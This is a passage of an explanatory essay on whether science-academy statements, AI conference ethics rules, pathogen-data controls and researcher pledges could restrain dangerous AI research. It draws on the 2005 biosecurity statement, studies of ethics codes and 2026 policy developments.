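NeurIPS also requires a checklist on research ethics and the work's effects on society, and rejects papers without one before reviewers read them. The 2005 statement had no such penalty, but this one applies only to leaving out the checklist, so an author who fills it in carelessly will still pass this step.

Reviewers can flag a paper for a separate ethics review. According to NeurIPS (2026), authors in some past cases got detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. The organisers keep the flag confidential, and authors of accepted papers decide whether to publish the ethics review. This protects authors from unfair suspicion but makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often the reviews change anything.

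Other venues have similar rules, often with softer wording. In its *Research Ethics*, ICML, another leading conference, expects authors to make a "reasonable effort" to identify risks and strongly encourages them to suggest ways to reduce those risks. The journal TMLR reserves the right to reject papers that violate key ethical principles, but only in rare situations.

These rules have spread by copying. ICML adapted its guidelines from the NeurIPS code, and ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for language research, is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. ECML PKDD, a European conference, took inspiration for its *Ethics* (2026) from the code of another conference, ICLR. The IAP had hoped that its principles would spread in this way, but few academies turned them into codes. Conference organisers have an advantage over academies because they can make a rule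 a condition of publication.

The main limitation is that reviewers see a paper after the authors have done the research, and often after they have posted it online. A frontier developer can also skip the conferences and announce a model on its own website.

### Have the academies written anything for AI?

The academies themselves have said less about dangerous AI research. In 2026 thirteen academies from the BRICS countries and their partners issued a joint statement on AI, including those of China and Nigeria, which both sat on the IAP's original biosecurity working group. The BRICS Science Academies (2026) wrote mainly about how AI could help development in areas such as health, farming and disaster warning. They mentioned opaque and biased medical systems, privacy and jobs, but not weapons, and they gave researchers no duties to prevent misuse. They came closest by suggesting a research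 network that could, among other things, share ethical and regulatory guidelines.

The IAP's successor, the InterAcademy Partnership, doesn't seem to have written norms for AI research. Its highlights for 2025 list work on climate, urban health, sexual harassment in academia and many other topics, but no text on AI norms and nothing on biosecurity. They mention AI by name only in connection with a workshop on wildfires. An individual academy may have gone further. The US National Academies published a study of AI and biosecurity in 2025 at the request of the Department of Defense, but the Institute for Protein Design describes it as an assessment of risks and benefits, not a set of duties for scientists.

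### How the texts compare with the five principles

The protein design commitments come closest to the 2005 statement in content, and they are stronger on refusing and reporting research. But the academies told all life scientists what they should do, while the protein designers made promises about their own work. The match is probably weakest on education, where the closest commitment seems to be a promise to work with governments and the public.

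They also cover only AI research that could help people cause mass harm with biology. The most prominent text on research that could produce systems people cannot control is *Pacing the Frontier*, which gives researchers no duties. The conference rules cover both kinds of research, and reviewers apply them, but they mainly require authors to discuss the risks.

| IAP principle | Protein design commitments, 2024 | Asilomar Principles, 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | AI conference rules |
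|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Refrain from research likely to cause overall harm | Developers assess capabilities before release | Warning about automated AI research, no duty | Authors identify and discuss risks |
| Safety and security | Buy DNA only from suppliers that screen | Protect facilities and monitoring systems | None | Release high-risk models with safeguards |
| Education and information | Work with governments and the public | Build shared understanding between countries | None | Guidance from ethics reviewers |
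| Accountability | Report concerning research practices | No duty to report | None | Reviewers can flag papers |
| Oversight | Review the principles regularly | Developers support stronger oversight | Request to the US government | Ethics review, rejection in rare cases |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nothing to check | Reviewers and organisers |

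## Would a statement of this kind restrain dangerous AI research?

Suppose a team has trained an AI model on virus genomes, including those of viruses that infect people, and plans to put its weights, the numbers it learned in training, online. Anyone who downloads the weights can run or retrain the model without asking, and the team can't take them back. The model is good at predicting how mutations change a virus, which would help vaccine designers but also anyone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

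The example is close to real cases. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) discusses two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers kept viral data out of the training set. Both models did worse on virus tasks as a result. But leaving the data out is only a partial safeguard. When some of the same researchers gave Evo 2 extra training on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting their sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

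### The five principles applied

The awareness principle requires the team to consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the release, and misuse is one of them. The refusal clause doesn't apply, because the model has a good use. The IAP gave no method for deciding how much risk is too much, or whether to share the model only with laboratories the team has vetted.

The safety principle covers people who handle pathogens and toxins, so it would not ordinarily apply to this team, which handles files. A generous reading of "good, safe and secure laboratory procedures" could include guarding the weights, but the team plans to give them away. The IAP also took its standard from law or common practice, and by Epoch AI's count, common practice in this field is to have no documented safeguard.

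Education would usefully teach the team that the BWC covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a weapon designed with the model would be as illegal as any other. That doesn't settle whether the team may release the model. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the United States' policy on dual-use research binds only institutions that take government grants. A private company could therefore teach its researchers the policy without being bound by it.

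Now suppose an engineer on the team thinks the release is reckless. The accountability principle applies to violations of the BWC or customary law, and publishing a research tool for peaceful purposes almost certainly violates neither. The engineer can still complain, but without the statement's support. Under the oversight principle, the team's leader, funder and reviewers should promote the other four principles, all of which allow the release.

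The team could therefore follow all five principles and still publish the weights. An AI version of the statement would presumably have stronger wording, perhaps borrowed from the protein designers' promise to avoid research likely to cause "overall harm", but the team would still be judging its own project.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five levels, according to how much each type is expected to help an AI model learn dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. The highest level would cover data on altered viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the natural strains. Researchers using data from the top two levels would work inside a secure computing environment, which should block the export of weights for models trained on high-hazard data, so a team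 could not release them.

The scheme covers only newly created data, and its levels are preliminary. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from plain sequences, which mostly fall at a low level, so the most restricted data may be less essential than the scheme implies.

### What a statement could still do

A statement takes little time or effort to produce. According to the Union der deutschen Akademien der Wissenschaften, the umbrella body of the German academies, over 60 academies endorsed the 2005 text in the months between the BWC's expert meeting in June and its political meeting in December. The BWC's members have spent far longer on one sentence about the Tianjin Guidelines. Speed matters even more in AI, where a text that took five years to negotiate would probably describe systems nobody used any more.

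Academies in rival states can also sign the same statement, as they did in 2005. This has some value for AI, since the United States and China both have leading developers.

A statement might also support engineers who object to dangerous work. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) lists giving employees a reason to refuse unethical work among the known benefits of a code. It also cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers objected to management but didn't take their concerns to the authorities. A written instruction from their national academy to do so might have helped, though an AI statement would need a wider duty to report than the IAP's.

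Finally, others can build on a statement, as the Dutch academy did with its code, though few academies followed.

### What would count as forbidden?

In 2005 the academies did not have to settle the hardest definition, which weapons were forbidden, because the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had already done so. No treaty does this for AI research. The BWC's purpose-based definition would also be a poor fit for research that might produce systems people cannot control, because nearly everyone who built such a system would have a peaceful purpose.

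Scientists don't always need a treaty to restrain dangerous research. Synthetic biologists recently agreed to halt their work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. They named a particular line of research, and an AI statement could do the same, for example by listing experiments that nobody should run without outside review. The list would go out of date quickly, so unlike the 2005 statement, it would need a revision date.

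A code can't stop people who want to cause harm, but such people often depend on what well-meaning researchers publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication matters most to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Published weights are especially useful to people who couldn't afford to train the model. In the example above, the team that supplies the attacker might read the code even if the attacker never does. This argument gets weaker as training gets cheaper, because more attackers can then train their own models.

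### Do lessons from biology carry over?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called the staged release "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

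Those arguments often hold for software flaws. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret does little to protect users. Publication therefore tends to help defenders more than attackers, at least after the software's maker has had time to fix the flaw.

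Defence is much harder in some other fields. Publishing how to make a new virus does less good if nobody can develop a vaccine, and there is still none for HIV. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge in the 1960s would have helped countries build nuclear bombs but would not have helped anyone build better shelters against them.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to defend against than software flaws, because it tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. This kind of fraud exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring everybody's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse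 in a significant fraction of cases.

Their warning against borrowing from a single field also counts against simply copying the 2005 biosecurity statement. But their analysis suggests that biology is a better guide to AI than computer security is, at least where defences are slow or don't exist. The pathogen model is an easy case because it belongs to both fields. For a model that finds software flaws, the older lessons about patching may still hold.

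Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude that excuse, and have researchers ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This rule would fit well in a code. An individual can't put it into effect alone, but a widely accepted code might.

### Who should judge the researchers?

Bloomfield and colleagues think that "end-to-end self-regulation is likely inappropriate" for the risks from AI trained on pathogen data. They base this on American experience. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of basic research, has run many of the oversight systems and delegated much of the work to committees at the institutions doing the research. This protects academic freedom but gives much authority to people who may not be objective. The committees often have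 to apply vague standards, such as whether a result is "reasonably anticipated". The rules also usually don't cover scientists without government funding.

They want an independent Pathogen Data Board with clear rules for all scientists, deadlines for its decisions and a right of appeal. Scientists would still classify their own data first, and institutional or regional committees would review their classifications. If Congress is slow, the NIH could start with its own rules, as it did after leading geneticists worked with an NIH panel on safety guidelines in the 1970s.

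They object to researchers controlling the process "end-to-end", not to researchers taking part. A statement could come before rules and supply some of their content. The danger is that governments treat the statement as a reason not to write any rules.

AI systems now also do part of the research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Google DeepMind, describes systems that generate hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out whole research workflows with little human supervision. Human scientists coordinate partly through trust, meetings and informal talk, but the team doubts that these methods suit the speed and scale of AI agents. It suggests that agents may need formal mechanisms, such as automatically enforced contracts and reputations that others can verify cryptographically.

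A code of conduct relies on its readers having a conscience and a career to protect, and an AI agent may have neither. However, people still decide what to build, which tools and data an agent gets, and whether to publish its results. The IAP told overseers to promote its principles among "those under their control, supervision or evaluation". This could reasonably apply to a scientist running a hundred AI agents, although that scientist could hardly check every step. Automatic checks on what the agents order or download would probably restrain them more than asking them to read a code.

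### When companies compete

Science academies have no authority over the companies that build the most capable AI models. Those companies' employees could still sign a statement, as over a thousand did with *Pacing the Frontier*, but signing is much easier than stopping work.

Stopping is hard because researchers face a collective action problem, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose there are ten researchers, and each one who stops work loses 4 points in pay and career prospects but slows the race a little, which is worth 1 point to each of the ten. A researcher who stops alone gains 1 point and loses 4, ending up 3 points worse off. If all ten stop, each gains 10 points and loses 4, ending up 6 points better off. Everyone would prefer that to nobody stopping, but each researcher does 3 points better by carrying on, whatever the others do.

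A conditional pledge is one attempt at a solution. Suppose each signer promises to stop only if at least five people sign. One researcher's result then depends on how many of the others have signed:

| Others who have signed | Researcher signs | Researcher doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | +2 | +5 |
| 9 | +6 | +9 |

If the pledge binds its signers only once five of the ten researchers have signed, nobody can end up stopping alone, so signing never leaves a researcher worse off than if the race had continued. The fifth researcher also has a reason to sign, because that signature brings the pledge into force. But once five others have signed, a researcher does better by holding out and continuing to work while they stop. Requiring all ten signatures would remove that incentive, but a single refusal would then keep the pledge from taking effect.

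A 2026 forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposes a conditional pledge inspired by the mirror life moratorium. Researchers would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees from each frontier developer signed. They could take leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but work only on safety. The post doesn't set K or N, and suggests starting with a survey of whether anyone would sign. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but their names would stay secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, the public would see only how many people had signed at each company, with the companies unnamed.

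The proposed list has seven developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and a shortage of signers at any one of them would block the pledge. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs. In the United States, fired staff on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. No method of verifying a work email address completely rules out the employer finding out. Leaving some companies out would make the pledge easier to trigger but less useful. One commenter estimated that the developers they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders. The post's author conceded that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact, since a walkout matters less if the AI systems keep working.

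AI companies could agree among themselves, and some politicians want them to. On 3 September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to negotiate it together and outsiders to be able to verify it. They said it would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

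Fifteen days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying users nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They mainly cite the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

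Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint also cites a statement from July, before that essay, by employees of the leading developers. The description of the statement matches *Pacing the Frontier*. So the plaintiffs are using a petition to the government as evidence of a conspiracy, even though they say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. These are only allegations, and publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from signing a deal. But the suit could still make company lawyers nervous about letting staff sign the next statement.

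The plaintiffs also accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down. A text like the 2005 statement, in which academies tell individual scientists what to refuse, looks safer on this point than a pact between rivals. But it does less to slow the race, because it doesn't assure anyone that competitors will stop too.

### Do professional norms change behaviour?

McNamara and colleagues tested this directly with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer, and gave them 11 ethical dilemmas. They showed about half the participants the ACM code and told them it was central to the company's culture. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

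McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the dilemmas, for students or professionals. That remained true when they counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the groups were too small to detect a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment compared a written code with a general reminder. Earlier studies in other professions had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical choices when people had a code.

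One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal. More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the real case afterwards was willing to write the cheating software, while some of the other students were. Students who remember the news may differ in other ways, but this suggests that a statement on AI should come with real cases of things going wrong.

Discussion may also work better than a document. In *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics* (2020), Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues studied 184 members of 34 American laboratories. Members of randomly chosen laboratories attended two sessions, totalling two and a half hours, where they discussed authorship and data management using one of their own projects. About four months later, they were more likely than the comparison group to find ethics relevant to their work, and they reported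 more respectful discussions and fewer disagreements. But only about 7% of laboratories enrolled, so the volunteers may have been unusually interested in ethics.

These results also came from a survey. In a follow-up paper, *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026) acknowledge that the trial did not examine whether research practices changed. They ran a similar discussion in 19 laboratories at another university, without randomising. Attitudes improved again, but of the 12 laboratories that supplied written data plans from before and after the discussion, nine had not changed them. Some members said their actual practices had improved anyway. One graduate student explained that before the discussion "we didn't really all agree that we needed to follow it". A national academy's statement could easily improve attitudes without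 changing practices, and in the survey by Greene and colleagues, most life scientists already fell short of a standard they accepted.

The most discouraging evidence is that scientists widely ignore the rules on disclosing AI use. Every major academic publisher has required disclosure since 2023. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, report that only 1% to 2% of papers comply in the fields where disclosure has been measured, although AI use is widespread. Disclosure puts authors at a disadvantage, because readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they know AI helped with it.

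Drawing on research about shared resources, Castellacci and colleagues argue that voluntary norms work well when others can see who is breaking them and those who comply benefit directly. With AI disclosure, the author bears the disadvantages of honesty while everyone shares the benefit, and it's hard to catch anyone who stays quiet. Restraint in dangerous AI research has much the same problem. A team that skips a risk assessment saves time, and outsiders may never find out.

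They also give the example of clinical trial registration, a norm that did take hold. Scientists at first resisted registering their plans in advance because it looked like an admission that nobody trusted them. Leading journals then began to require registration and display it, and over roughly a decade it became a mark of quality. The websites that host model weights could do something similar by showing on each model's page whether its developers had published a risk assessment. The academies don't run those sites, but they could ask for this in a statement.
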